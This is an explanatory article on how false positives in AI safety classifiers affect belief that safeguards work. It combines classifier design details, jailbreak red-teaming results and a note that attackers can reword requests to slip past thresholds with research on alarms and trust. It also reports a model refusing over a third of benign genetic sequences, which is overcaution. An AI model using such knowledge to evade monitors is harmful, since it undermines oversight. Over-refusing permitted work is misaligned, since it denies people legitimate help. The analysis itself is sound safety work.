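# How Visible False Positives in Safety Classifiers Affect Belief That Safeguards Work

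## Safety classifiers, their two kinds of error, and who sees each

A safety classifier is an automated system that sorts requests to an AI model, and the model's answers, into allowed and blocked. AI companies use classifiers to keep their models from helping with a few especially dangerous tasks, such as making chemical weapons or breaking into computer networks. Spam filters and airport baggage scanners work in much the same way, and all of these systems make two kinds of error. They block some harmless items, which are called false positives, and let through some harmful ones, which are called misses.

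People rarely see both kinds of error that a safety classifier makes. A student knows at once when a chatbot wrongly rejects a chemistry question, but attacks that a classifier stops or misses usually go unseen. The public therefore mostly sees false positives, and some people conclude from them that the safeguards protect nobody. It is not known how common that conclusion is. Judging whether it is sound starts with understanding how a classifier works.

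### How a classifier decides

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a design from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. One classifier reads the user's request. A second reads the answer as the model produces it and, after every token (a word or part of one), scores how likely the whole answer is to be harmful. If the score passes a threshold that the engineers set in advance, the system cuts the answer off. Both classifiers are language models that Anthropic trained on examples generated from a written list of rules. The rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry but not of how to purify restricted chemicals.

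*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a later version that judges each answer together with the request that prompted it, because some answers look innocent on their own. It also works in two stages. First, a probe of the model's internal activity screens all traffic, which takes very little compute, as Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains. Suspicious exchanges then go to a stronger classifier. In an earlier two-stage prototype, about a tenth of all traffic went on to the second check, and users noticed nothing, since a false alarm at the first stage only uses extra computing time.

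Developers choose where to set a classifier's threshold, and lowering it blocks more harmful items but also more harmless ones. For their early prototypes, Cunningham and colleagues started from the refusal rate they would tolerate and set thresholds so that the system would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges.

Every item then ends in one of four ways:

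| Outcome | The item is | The classifier | Who usually finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct block | harmful | blocks it | the sender; the company sees a block but not the sender's intent |
| Miss | harmful | allows it | the sender |
| False positive | harmless | blocks it | the sender; the company sees a block but not the sender's intent |
| Correct pass | harmless | allows it | nobody has a reason to notice |

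The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier blocks, and the catch rate is the share of harmful items that it blocks. Precision is the share of blocked items that are harmful. The base rate is the share of all items, before filtering, that are harmful.

*BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening genetic designs for biological hazards, reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refused to screen 82.8% of the toxins it was given and 37.6% of the benign sequences. The model itself refused, with no separate classifier involved, but if a refusal counts as a block, the first figure is a catch rate and the second a false positive rate. Precision, the share of refusals that hit a toxin, also depends on how common toxins are. It would be about 69% if half of all sequences were toxins, and about 2% if one in a hundred were. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, stopped only one benign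 sequence, over letter codes that it wrongly treated as invalid, so its users would have had almost nothing to complain about even though it let every toxin through.

Companies tend to publish a simpler figure, the share of all traffic that their classifiers block. Cunningham and colleagues report 0.05%, or one exchange in 2,000, for their final system, against 0.38% for the previous one. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, the false positive rate across all users cannot be much higher than the share blocked. It can be far higher for people who work close to a forbidden subject. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards blocked almost all biology questions, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

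### The safety margin

Some false positives are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that classifiers sometimes miss dangerous content and that some users manage to trick them (a "jailbreak"). The company therefore sets its classifiers to let through only requests that look very clearly safe. This blocks a band of requests that it knows are probably benign, which it calls a safety margin. A harmful request that looks milder than it is will still tend to be blocked, and a user who gets a short way past the classifier reaches only material in the margin, which is very unlikely to do harm. Anthropic wrote that it expected the false positives to frustrate people and accepted them so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely.

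A second gray area, beyond the margin, consists of "dual-use" requests, which could serve a defender or an attacker, a vaccine researcher or a weapon maker. Anthropic also blocks these on purpose, and it defines a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside the scope it is meant to cover. By that definition, the classifier is correct when it blocks an honest virologist's dual-use question. The virologist will probably disagree, and is right by the ordinary definition of a false positive, which is a harmless item that gets blocked. A company's count of its false positives can therefore be well below its users' count even when both report accurately.

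In an essay on AI guardrails, Mike Loukides, who writes for O'Reilly Radar, explains the trade-off between the two kinds of error with the receiver operating characteristic, a curve that plots a classifier's catch rate against its false positive rate as the threshold changes. Loukides notes that the only way to be sure of stopping every dangerous item is to block everything, while avoiding all false positives would require blocking nothing. Changing the threshold moves a classifier to a different point on the same curve. Improving its sensitivity (d′), or how well it separates harmful from harmless items at any threshold, raises the whole curve.

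False positives can fall because a classifier improves or because a company decides to permit more. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that a retrained classifier, better at telling benign questions from dual-use ones, had cut Fable 5's biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. A fallback sends a blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. For a later model, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because the company now lets users search for software vulnerabilities. An outsider can't tell from either figure alone whether the number of misses rose, fell or stayed the same.

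### Who sees which outcome

The user blocked by a false positive sees it, and is often the only person who can recognize it as an error. Loukides had used Claude for months to gather each day's technology news when the routine stopped with a message that the model's safeguards had flagged it. According to the message, the safeguards were intentionally broad and could flag legitimate work. The trigger was a description of one news site, which mentioned vulnerabilities and exploits. Loukides knew the purpose was harmless, but the company had only the text to judge by.

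Developers choose whether to show users even this much. According to LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash*, Anthropic at first hid one set of safeguards from the users they affected, then called that the wrong trade-off.

Unlike a false positive, a correct block is invisible to outsiders, because the sender has every reason to keep quiet about it. The company has a record of the block, but it must guess whether the sender was serious, and it can seldom demonstrate the harm that would have followed. Someone who never tries because they heard the safeguards are strong leaves no record, and doesn't appear in the table above, because the classifier has nothing to score.

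Misses are hard to see because the classifier raises no alarm. Anthropic also analyzes patterns of misuse after the fact, which may reveal some of them. Otherwise, someone has to look for them deliberately. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version of their system and offered up to $15,000 for a method that worked universally. In a separate automated test of a later version, the model with classifiers refused more than 95% of attempted jailbreaks, compared with 14% without them. That test used attacks the researchers had collected or generated, and real attackers may try others. A company can therefore measure how often it turns people away on live traffic, but it has to estimate how often it stops dangerous requests from staged attacks. The imbalance is worse for outsiders, who may hear of a miss only when a researcher publishes it.

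### Annoying, unfair, inaccurate, ineffective

Someone who runs into a false positive may conclude that the safeguard is annoying, unfair, inaccurate, or ineffective. Any of these judgments can be true while the others are false.

A filter meant to keep a chatbot from helping poisoners can be slow, unfair, inaccurate or ineffective, and each problem can occur largely without the others. If the filter always decides correctly but takes thirty seconds per question, it is only annoying. If it is quick and almost never wrong, but its few errors all fall on people who write in Bengali, it is unfair, even though its overall error rate is excellent and most users are never affected. If it stops nearly every poisoner but also flags a fifth of all harmless chemistry questions, whoever asks them, it is inaccurate. Few people will mind, though, if it hands everything it flags to a weaker model that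 handles ordinary chemistry well. Finally, if the same recipes are on the first page of a web search, a filter that is fast, even-handed and right about every request it scores would give nobody cause to complain, but it would prevent no poisonings.

Only the last of these filters can fairly be called theater. A safeguard's effectiveness depends on its catch rate and on what a blocked person can do next, and an ordinary user who encounters a false positive can't directly see either.

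People still move from judging one kind of error to judging the other. Loukides writes about lost work and the oddity of treating well-known news sites as a security risk, then remarks near the end of the essay that "bad guys will always figure out how to do bad stuff." That may be true, but the episode was a false positive and is not evidence about misses. Loukides asks for a better balance and does not call the safeguards theater. A reader commenting on the essay goes further, arguing that if filters before and after the model are each 98% reliable, multiplying those rates gives a lower combined reliability, and the result may be only an illusion of safety.

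That calculation applies to false positives. A harmless request has to pass both filters, so if each wrongly blocks 2%, together they block about 4%. A harmful request also has to pass both, so if each misses 2% and their errors are independent, only 0.04% get through. The true figure would be higher, because attackers who beat one filter often have a better chance against the next. Still, adding the second filter makes the system both more irritating and more protective, and the comment mistook the irritation for evidence that the system wasn't more protective.

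### Where the charge of theater comes from

The phrase "security theater" comes from Bruce Schneier, a security technologist. The entry *Security Theater* traces it to page 38 of Schneier's book *Beyond Fear*, where it describes countermeasures that "provide the feeling of security instead of the reality." Schneier (2003) announced the book in the August issue of the newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, and by September 1 the *Toronto Star* had run the headline "Security-as-theatre intrusive, ineffective." Double-Tongued Dictionary's *security theater* more cautiously credits Schneier with popularizing the term, "if not" coining it. Schneier claims to have coined it in a 2022 essay, listed under *Entries Tagged "security theater"* on the author's website.

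The headline combined two complaints that Schneier's definition separates, that a measure is intrusive and that it is theater. In *In Praise of Security Theater*, Schneier (2007) gives an example of theater that hardly bothers anyone. A hospital put electronic ankle bracelets on newborns to guard against abduction, a risk he puts at one in 375,000, and the bracelets reassure the parents. Intrusive measures can also provide real security. The same *Crypto-Gram* issue describes airport baggage scanners as very good at finding explosives and prone to a very high false positive rate, though it adds that the false alarms can give an attacker cover. In the 2022 essay, Schneier writes that security fails either by not stopping a bad actor or by blocking an innocent person, and that against catastrophic attacks we want it to stop every bad actor, even if that makes it less usable. This is close to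 Anthropic's case for a safety margin.

The post "Public-facing Censorship Is Safety Theater, Causing Reputational Damage" was an early accusation of safety theater against AI filters. A writer called Yitz published it on the forum LessWrong on September 23, 2022, according to the forum's index page *Censorship*, about two months before ChatGPT came out. It mainly criticized image generators and the language models of the time. It opens with a user whose innocuous prompt is blocked and whose next prompt produces something offensive. Yitz then argues that a company that releases a capable model, and describes it well enough for others to copy, has in effect released the harmful capability too, with a delay of perhaps a few months. Yitz reasons that a company that believed in the danger would not have released the model, so the filter mainly protects the company from liability, and hides what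 the model can do without removing it. Yitz also argues that when companies present such filters as "AI safety," the public learns to dismiss the whole field, much as showy cleaning during the COVID-19 pandemic reduced trust in health authorities.

The opening scene fits a filter against offensive pictures much better than one against weapons advice. Users can see a picture filter's misses as easily as its false positives, but ordinary users never send the requests that would expose a miss in a weapons filter. One commenter also objected that the liability argument leaves out people other than the user and the company. A filter that stops a faked photograph protects the person in it, whatever the company's motives. Such a filter can therefore do some good, but this example doesn't establish how much.

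The strongest objection to Yitz's account of public opinion is that it relies on a handful of tweets, found by searching for "AI safety" and "AI ethics." A critic replied that for each of these tweets, one could find two arguing the opposite. Yitz may still have been right about the public, but the tweets cannot establish it. Someone who mocks a filter as censorship may find it annoying or unfair and have no opinion on whether it stops anyone dangerous.

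## What a false positive implies about missed threats, in theory

A false positive shows how a classifier treated one harmless request. It can also be indirect evidence about missed threats, because the same scores and threshold produce both kinds of error. That evidence can raise or lower confidence in the safeguard, depending on what the observer was unsure of before seeing the false positive.

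### Two overlapping curves

Signal detection theory describes decisions that rest on uncertain evidence. In a typical experiment, a person sits in a dark room and says whether a faint light has come on. Stray nerve activity can look like a light, so the person sometimes reports one that isn't there and sometimes misses one that is. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) applies the theory to automated alerts.

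The same theory fits a safety classifier's scores. In the simplest version, the scores of harmless requests follow a normal curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of harmful requests follow a curve of the same shape with a mean of d′, so a larger d′ means less overlap. If t is the threshold and Φ(x) stands for the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x, then:

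False positive rate = 1 − Φ(t)

Catch rate = 1 − Φ(t − d′)

Four imaginary filters show how the rates of false positives and missed threats change. Their false positive rates are far higher than the rates AI companies report, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

| Filter | d′ | t | False positive rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2 | 1 | 15.9% | 84% |
| Lenient | 2 | 2 | 2.3% | 50% |
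| Poor | 1 | 0.5 | 30.9% | 69% |
| Good | 3 | 1.5 | 6.7% | 93% |

The cautious and lenient filters separate harmful from harmless requests equally well and differ only in their thresholds. The poor and good filters both have a threshold halfway between the two curves but differ in how well they separate the requests.

### Doubts about the threshold and doubts about quality

Suppose a chemistry teacher knows that a filter has a d′ of 2, but not whether the company chose the cautious threshold or the lenient one. The teacher considers the two equally likely, and so expects the filter to catch 67% of poisoners, the average of the two catch rates. Then the filter blocks a harmless question about making soap. The cautious filter blocks harmless questions about seven times as often as the lenient one, so by Bayes' rule the odds are now about seven to one that the filter is cautious. The mistake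 wastes some of the teacher's time, but it also raises the expected catch rate to 80%.

Now suppose the teacher knows that the threshold is halfway between the curves but not whether the filter is good or poor. If the two are equally likely, the expected catch rate is 81%. The poor filter blocks harmless questions between four and five times as often as the good one, so after the same blocked question the teacher should be about 82% sure of having the poor one. The expected catch rate then falls to 73%.

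A false positive should therefore raise the expected catch rate for someone unsure about the threshold and lower it for someone unsure about the filter's quality. In general, the expected catch rate changes by the covariance between the false positive rate and the catch rate, taken over all the filters the observer thinks possible, divided by the average false positive rate. A false positive is reassuring if the filters that block more harmless requests also tend to catch more harmful ones. Most people are unsure about both threshold and quality. Someone who gave all four filters in the table equal odds would raise their expected catch rate only from 74% to 76%, so they would learn almost nothing about misses.

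Even the teacher who doubts the filter's quality ends up far from calling it theater, because the worst filter the teacher considered still catches 69% of harmful requests. An observer would reach that conclusion only if they already suspected that the filter might be useless. A filter with a d′ of 0 cannot tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and with a threshold of 0.5 it blocks 30.9% of each. Someone who initially thought there was a 10% chance of having that filter and a 90% chance of having the good one should raise the 10% to about 33% after a single false positive.

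The suspicion should not last long if the filter is good, provided the user also counts the requests that go through. Suppose the teacher who was unsure whether the filter was the poor one or the good one sends twenty harmless questions and has one blocked. The poor filter would block about six of the twenty on average, and the good one only one or two. The teacher should now be about 98% sure that the filter is good and expect a catch rate of 93%. Each question that goes through is weak evidence, and the first would raise the expected catch rate only from 81% to 83%. Together, though, the nineteen outweigh the one block. A user who remembers only the block will wrongly suspect that the filter is poor, even if they reason correctly from what they remember.

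A company can try to settle the matter by announcing that it set the threshold low on purpose, as Anthropic did with its safety margin. If users believe it, they should read a false positive more as the first teacher did. But a company with a poor classifier has just as much reason to blame its mistakes on caution, so the announcement is more convincing with test results.

The curves also describe a fixed set of harmful requests, but real attackers reword theirs to look milder. If attackers can lower their scores by 1, the cautious filter's catch rate falls from 84% to 50% and the lenient filter's from 50% to 16%, while the false positive rates stay the same.

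### Absurd mistakes

Some false positives are hard to explain by a cautiously low threshold. Suppose a filter blocks a user who has typed only "hello." If a greeting scores lower than 99% of harmless requests, a threshold low enough to block it would block those requests too. The user can rule out such a threshold by sending almost any other harmless request and seeing it go through.

The classifier's scores may be a poor measure of danger. In that case the expected catch rate should fall, as it did for the teacher who doubted the filter's quality, and probably further, since a good classifier would almost never block a greeting. But the greeting's own score may not have caused the block. The classifier may have read earlier messages along with it, or the surrounding software may have a fault. A fault that blocked one request in a thousand at random would stop many greetings but barely change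 the catch rate.

An absurd mistake is still a reason to worry about the company's engineering. A company that released one obvious fault may have released others, including some that let harmful requests through. How much to worry depends on whether the company can find and explain the cause. Until then, a blocked greeting is better evidence of low quality or a bug than a blocked question about toxins, which a well-built, cautious filter would likely stop now and then.

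### When nearly every block is wrong

Real threats are much rarer than the examples so far might suggest. Suppose a filter catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless ones. If it receives 100 million requests and 100 are harmful, it blocks 95 harmful requests and about 100,000 harmless ones. About one block in a thousand is correct, even though the filter misses only five harmful requests.

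A journalist with a thousand blocked requests from this filter would probably find one harmful request among them, or none. The journalist could fairly report that nearly every block was a mistake, but not that the filter never stops a harmful request. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, separate the chance of a signal before an alarm from the chance after it. A reliable alarm has to raise that chance, but it need not make a signal likely. In this example, a block raises the chance that a request is harmful from one in a million to about one in a thousand, so the sender is still almost certainly innocent.

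The filter in this example is also extremely good. Meyer and Kuchar's formula for calculating d′ from the two rates gives about 4.7, compared with 3 for the good filter in the table. If the company raised the threshold without improving the classifier until half of all blocks were correct, the filter would catch only 42 or 43 of the 100 harmful requests.

Whether 100,000 mistaken blocks are worth it depends on what a miss costs. Meyer and Kuchar set out the standard rule, in which the best threshold depends on the base rate and on the cost of a false positive relative to a miss:

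β* = (1 − p) / p × (cost of a false positive / cost of a miss)

In this formula, p is the base rate, and the classifier should block a request when its score is at least β* times as likely among harmful requests as among harmless ones. The filter in the example blocks at a ratio of about 31. If one request in a million is harmful, this threshold is right when a miss does about 33,000 times as much damage as a mistaken block. That would be far too cautious for a filter against rude jokes, but it could be too lenient for one against chemical weapons, where a mistaken block may waste a few minutes and a miss may lead to deaths.

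Meyer and Kuchar describe a large body of research in which people who had to detect signals themselves adjusted their thresholds too little when signals became rarer or the stakes changed. Judging a filter from the outside is a different task. Still, if trained inspectors and readers of dental X-rays have trouble with base rates, it would be surprising if most chatbot users expected 999 out of 1,000 flags from a good filter to be wrong.

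A high number of false positives is not a sign that a filter works well. A filter that blocked one request in a thousand at random would block harmless users as often as the filter in the example, but it would catch about 0.1% of harmful requests instead of 95%. Nobody could tell the two filters apart from the rate of complaints by harmless users. The content of the blocked requests might help, since a random filter would be as likely to block a greeting or a recipe as a toxicology question.

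### Availability

Psychologists have described several habits of judgment that could make people react to false positives more strongly than this arithmetic justifies. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They considered this shortcut usually reasonable, because common things tend to be easier to remember. It causes errors when something other than frequency makes an example memorable.

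In one study, Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, K, L, N, R and V, appears more often as the first or third letter of a word. All five are more common in third place, but words are easier to find by their first letter, and 105 people chose first place for most of the letters. In another study, people listened to lists of 39 names, 19 of famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Of the 99 people asked which sex had more names, 80 wrongly chose the one with the famous names. People in a separate group, who wrote down the names they remembered, recalled on average 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the 20 others.

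Users remember a blocked question more easily than the thousands that went through, just as people remember famous names more easily than others. The availability heuristic therefore predicts that users will overestimate how often a filter makes mistakes, which is a judgment about its accuracy. To conclude that the filter is ineffective, they would have to make a further inference, such as assuming that it stopped few attacks because they can't recall any. That inference is plausible, but Tversky and Kahneman did not test anything like it.

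The result of the letter study has held up. FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one successful replication, published in 2016, with about 2,900 participants. The cause of the error is less certain. Only eight consonants are more common in third place than in first, and Tversky and Kahneman chose all five of their letters from those eight. A person who assumed that consonants usually come first would therefore be wrong about all five, despite being right about most consonants. There is weaker support for a related claim, that people judge frequency by how easily they can recall examples. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) argues that publication bias, the tendency of journals to print only positive results, can fully explain 200 significant findings in favor of this claim. It also notes that the only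 registered replication did not support the effect. It seems safe to say that vivid cases can distort people's sense of frequency, though the mechanism is less clear.

### The asymmetry of trust

A second line of research concerns trust in the people who manage a danger. Slovic (1993) argued in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. Slovic and colleagues gave people 45 statements about the management of a nuclear power plant, some good news (the plant keeps careful records) and some bad (officials falsified records), and asked how each would change their trust. Bad news lowered trust more than good news raised it. Eiser and White (2006) reanalyzed the answers in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, using a scale from −7 to 7, and found an average effect of −4.73 for bad news and 3.07 for good.

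Slovic's explanation fits safety classifiers well. Failures tend to be specific events, while success is often a day on which nothing happened, and it is hard to say how many good events such a day should count for. A working classifier produces many of these days. Slovic did not see the stronger reaction to failures as a sign of public ignorance or irrationality, and the arithmetic above supports that view up to a point. When the teacher doubted the filter's quality, one false positive lowered the expected catch rate by eight points, while one successful question raised it by two. Rare events carry more information than common ones, so a larger reaction to each failure does not by itself show that anyone has overreacted.

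Later studies also found the asymmetry, but with limits. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found a similar result in a British survey of 396 people about genetically modified food. In two surveys on nuclear power and the food supply, *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) found that both people's initial trust and whether the news was good or bad mattered. According to Eiser and White's account of that work, people who already distrusted the nuclear industry found bad news more informative, while good news had more effect on those who trusted it. A false positive might likewise have more effect on someone who already dislikes the company.

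*Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry* (White and Eiser, 2005) compared single events with general policies, and nuclear power with other industries. For nuclear power, a single good event raised trust by 0.83 on a three-point scale and a single bad one lowered it by 1.55, but good and bad policies had almost equal effects, of 1.69 and 1.68. For the pharmaceutical industry, which participants viewed more favorably, good news moved trust more than bad. The sample was small, but the nuclear power results suggest that a company would gain more trust from describing how it tests its classifier than from announcing one attack it stopped.

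In *Marginal Trust in Risk Managers*, White and Eiser (2006) also tested whether people treat false alarms differently from misses. They proposed that the public judges risk managers by how well they tell danger from safety and how cautious they are when unsure, as in signal detection theory, and also by how open they are about what happened. Participants read about a nuclear plant whose managers shut it down and warned the neighbors because of an alarm that turned out to be faulty. Trust in the managers rose, and by more than when the alarm was correct. White and Eiser call this rise in trust after an openly admitted mistake the "False Alarm Effect." Trust fell most after a miss that the managers had hidden. Overall, whether the managers had been right made no significant difference to trust.

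These participants reasoned like the teacher who doubted the threshold, and took a false alarm as a sign of caution. White and Johnson (2010), in *The Intuitive Detection Theorist (IDT) Model of Trust in Hazard Managers*, combined seven studies by two research teams and found that perceived skill, caution and openness together explained 43% of the differences in trust on average. Caution can therefore increase trust, contrary to what a simple asymmetry would predict. But the nuclear story described a single false alarm that had no consequences for the reader. Eiser and White expected trust to fall after several false alarms in a row, and doubted that the effect would extend to a police officer who shoots an innocent suspect. A user whose work has stopped because of a filter is affected more than the reader but less than the suspect.

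### Algorithm aversion

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on it, with about 2,400 people in all. In the first, participants played admissions officers at a business school and predicted how well real students had done there. Some first saw 15 of a statistical model's forecasts along with the true results, some made 15 forecasts of their own, some did both, and some did neither. All then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or their own.

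The model outperformed human forecasters in every experiment. The humans' errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in the student task and 90% to 97% larger in a task about airline passengers. Yet in all four experiments that compared the groups, people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. In the first experiment, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing human forecasts, which had larger errors, significantly lowered confidence in the human in only one of the four experiments.

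Some of that loss of confidence was reasonable, because the model's forecasts of student rankings were off by about 23 percentile points on average and some people had expected better. Choosing against the model afterward is harder to defend. Of the 741 people who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better. In three of the four experiments, even these people were significantly less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform. This is stronger evidence of overreaction than a trust rating, because the participants had seen the comparison and gave up money by ignoring it.

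The 2015 experiments were about the effect of seeing an algorithm make mistakes, as Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation*. The finding does not show that people dislike algorithms in general, although researchers have often read it that way, and Logg, Minson and Moore argue that people often prefer algorithmic judgment to human judgment. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) summarizes later work in which attitudes toward algorithms are favorable in some situations and unfavorable in others, although people who expect near-perfect performance lose trust quickly after an error. The measurements are also ambiguous. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public rejected correct advice from an algorithm 45.1% of the time, and a sample from the military academy at West Point rejected it 44.4% of the time, but the study acknowledges that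 some of them may simply have been confident in their own answers.

People's confidence in their own answer matters a great deal with false positives, because someone whose harmless request is blocked already knows it was harmless. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) reports an experiment in which 75 people took a picture-memory test with an automated aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and rated their trust in it after each of 40 questions. Failures changed trust more than successes did. A failure lowered trust somewhat more when people had got the answer right on their own, though this difference was only marginally significant. A success raised trust more when they had got the answer wrong. Harmless users of a safety classifier have plenty of chances to see it block requests they know are harmless, but almost none to see it catch something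 they would have missed.

Yang and colleagues measured trust in an aid's advice, and Dietvorst and colleagues measured which forecaster people would bet on. Both results concern how accurate an algorithm seems. Participants in neither study had to judge whether the algorithm prevented any harm.

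## Controlled experiments with alarms, detection aids and chatbot refusals

Research on alarms can help explain whether people believe safeguards work. Like a safety classifier, an alarm can go off when nothing is wrong or stay silent when something is, and its users have to decide what to make of its silence. Researchers distinguish two kinds of trust in alarms. Compliance means acting on an alarm when it sounds, and reliance means relaxing while it is silent. A nurse complies with a heart monitor by hurrying to the bed whenever it beeps, and relies on it by doing paperwork between beeps.

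Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012) argue in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* that compliance, or trust in an alarm, should depend on the alarm's precision, the share of alarms that are right. Reliance, or trust in the alarm's silence, should depend on the share of silences that are right, which falls as misses become more common. Someone who knows both shares has no reason to trust the silence less because of false alarms. People who do so anyway reason much like a chatbot user who gets blocked over a harmless question and concludes that dangerous ones get through.

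### An alarm that never missed

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students do two tasks at once. The students used a joystick to follow a target that kept drifting away, and they pressed a key if the needle on a deliberately hard-to-read gauge left a safe range. After some practice, each student did 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the needle left the range in half of them. Eight students had no aid. The rest had an automated aid with a synthesized voice that alerted them when it detected that the needle had left the range. The researchers told these students whether their aid was perfect and, if not, which kind of error to expect.

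| Aid | Correct alarms | False alarms | Misses | Students' detection score (d′) | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 3.03 | 0.82 s |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 3.20 | 0.42 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 2.04 | 1.91 s |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 2.61 | 0.88 s |

The detection score is d′ calculated from the students' own answers, including any help they got from the aid. The aid prone to false alarms caught every failure, yet students who had it did worse than students with no aid. Even when its alarm was genuine, they took 1.69 seconds to respond, compared with 0.41 seconds for students with the perfect aid, probably because they checked the gauge first. Students with the miss-prone aid responded to its alarms in 0.37 seconds. They knew those alarms were always right, and by watching the gauge themselves they caught about 95% of the failures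 the aid missed. As the theory predicts, false alarms reduced compliance but misses did not.

A student whose aid never misses a failure can concentrate on the joystick and ignore the gauge until the aid alerts them. Dixon and colleagues therefore measured reliance by tracking errors in the first seconds of each trial, before any failure or alarm. Students with the aid prone to false alarms tracked significantly worse than those with the perfect aid, which suggests that they relied on their aid less and watched the gauge even though the aid never missed a failure. Their average error of 243 was also higher than the 182 of students with the miss-prone aid, but that difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish that false alarms reduced reliance more than misses did.

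Dixon and colleagues offer three explanations. The constant alarms may have distracted students. The false ones may have been so noticeable and annoying that students came to see the aid as generally unreliable, without distinguishing false alarms from misses. Or students may have looked at the gauge early to be ready to check the next alarm. Only the second explanation, a general loss of trust, resembles the inference that a filter with many false positives must also let threats through.

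It seems at least as likely that the students watched the gauge to be ready for the next alarm. The aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, and 32 of those alarms were false, so a student could be nearly certain of having to check the gauge within seconds. Dixon and colleagues doubt this explanation because the students responded slowly, but looking early may not help much when a gauge is so hard to read. The students' answers also suggest that they still trusted the aid's silence, even though they watched the gauge. When the aid was correctly silent, they agreed with it 92% of the time, about as often as students with the perfect aid (93%) and more often than students with the miss-prone one (82%).

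### Doubting the all-clear

In a more precise test by Wiczorek and colleagues, sixty students looked at blurred grids of nine digits and decided whether each contained a 3, a task that resembles screening luggage. In some blocks, an aid gave its verdict before each grid appeared, showing a red cue for a threat and a green cue, rather than silence, for no threat. After every grid, the students learned whether they had answered correctly, so they could notice the aid's misses as easily as its false alarms.

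For half the students, the green cue was right 90% of the time, and the researchers varied only the red cue, which was right 95% of the time for one group and 75% for another. Students with the more precise aid relied on the green cue, in that it made them less inclined to report a threat than they were without an aid. Students with the less precise aid did not rely on it, although their scores without the aid suggest that they would have been right only about 70% of the time at first.

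The students stopped trusting the green all-clear from the aid that missed slightly fewer threats, which is close to the mistake at issue with safety classifiers. Half the pictures contained a 3, so the reported figures imply that the less precise aid caught about 92% of the threats and the more precise one about 89%. The students were right that the less precise aid was worse overall, with a d′ of 1.93 against 3.03, but wrong to extend that judgment to its green cue, which was as reliable as the other group's.

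Misses did not have a matching effect on compliance. The remaining students were in two groups. The red cue was right 90% of the time for both, while the green cue was right 75% of the time for one group and 95% for the other. Both groups complied with the red cue about equally. With only about 15 students in each group, the experiment could have failed to detect a small difference, but there was no sign of a large one.

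A popular explanation for the asymmetry is that people notice false alarms more easily than misses. Rice and McCarley proposed it in 2011, after finding that false alarms lowered both compliance and reliance while misses lowered only reliance. It cannot fully explain the grid experiment, in which feedback exposed both kinds of error. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may still pay closer attention to events that come with an alert. They also suggest that people are more afraid of causing a miss than a false alarm, so any doubt about an aid makes them check for themselves. People who double-check for that reason do not necessarily believe that the aid is useless.

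False alarms do not always do more harm than misses. In *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2018), participants screened simulated baggage alone or with an aid prone to either false alarms or misses. A points system encouraged some to be cautious and others to be lenient. Participants with the miss-prone aid were quicker to report targets that were present, but there was no general difference between the effects of false alarms and misses on speed or accuracy. McCarley had co-written the earlier studies that found such a difference, and this experiment was partly an attempt to replicate it.

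### When people can see the misses

How obvious an error is may affect trust more than whether it is a miss or a false alarm. Madhavan and colleagues (2006) found that people lost trust in a detection aid that failed on images they considered easy, and then disagreed with it more on difficult images too. Müller (2025) notes in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* that misses and false alarms did similar damage to trust when both were easy to spot. A wrongly blocked question is nearly always easy for a chatbot user to spot.

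Müller's own experiments show how people judge an AI when they can see all its errors. In each of three experiments, 33 people looked at short series of photographs taken near railway tracks, in which a simulated AI had highlighted the people it detected. They rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100. In the second experiment, participants judged misses more harshly than false alarms. The average rating was 95.1 for series with perfect detection, 78.8 for series with false alarms, and 65.3 for series with misses.

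The difference came mostly from how much danger the missed person was in. Ratings averaged 38.3 when the AI missed someone on the tracks right in front of the train, and 80.1 when it missed someone far away and off the tracks, which was slightly better than the average for false alarms. Misses and false alarms received similar ratings at locations off the tracks and at least 40 meters from the train. Müller had told participants that the AI could only detect people, not judge whether they were in danger, but they took the danger into account anyway. If the public could see a weapons filter's misses as clearly, it would probably consider them far more serious than a blocked homework question.

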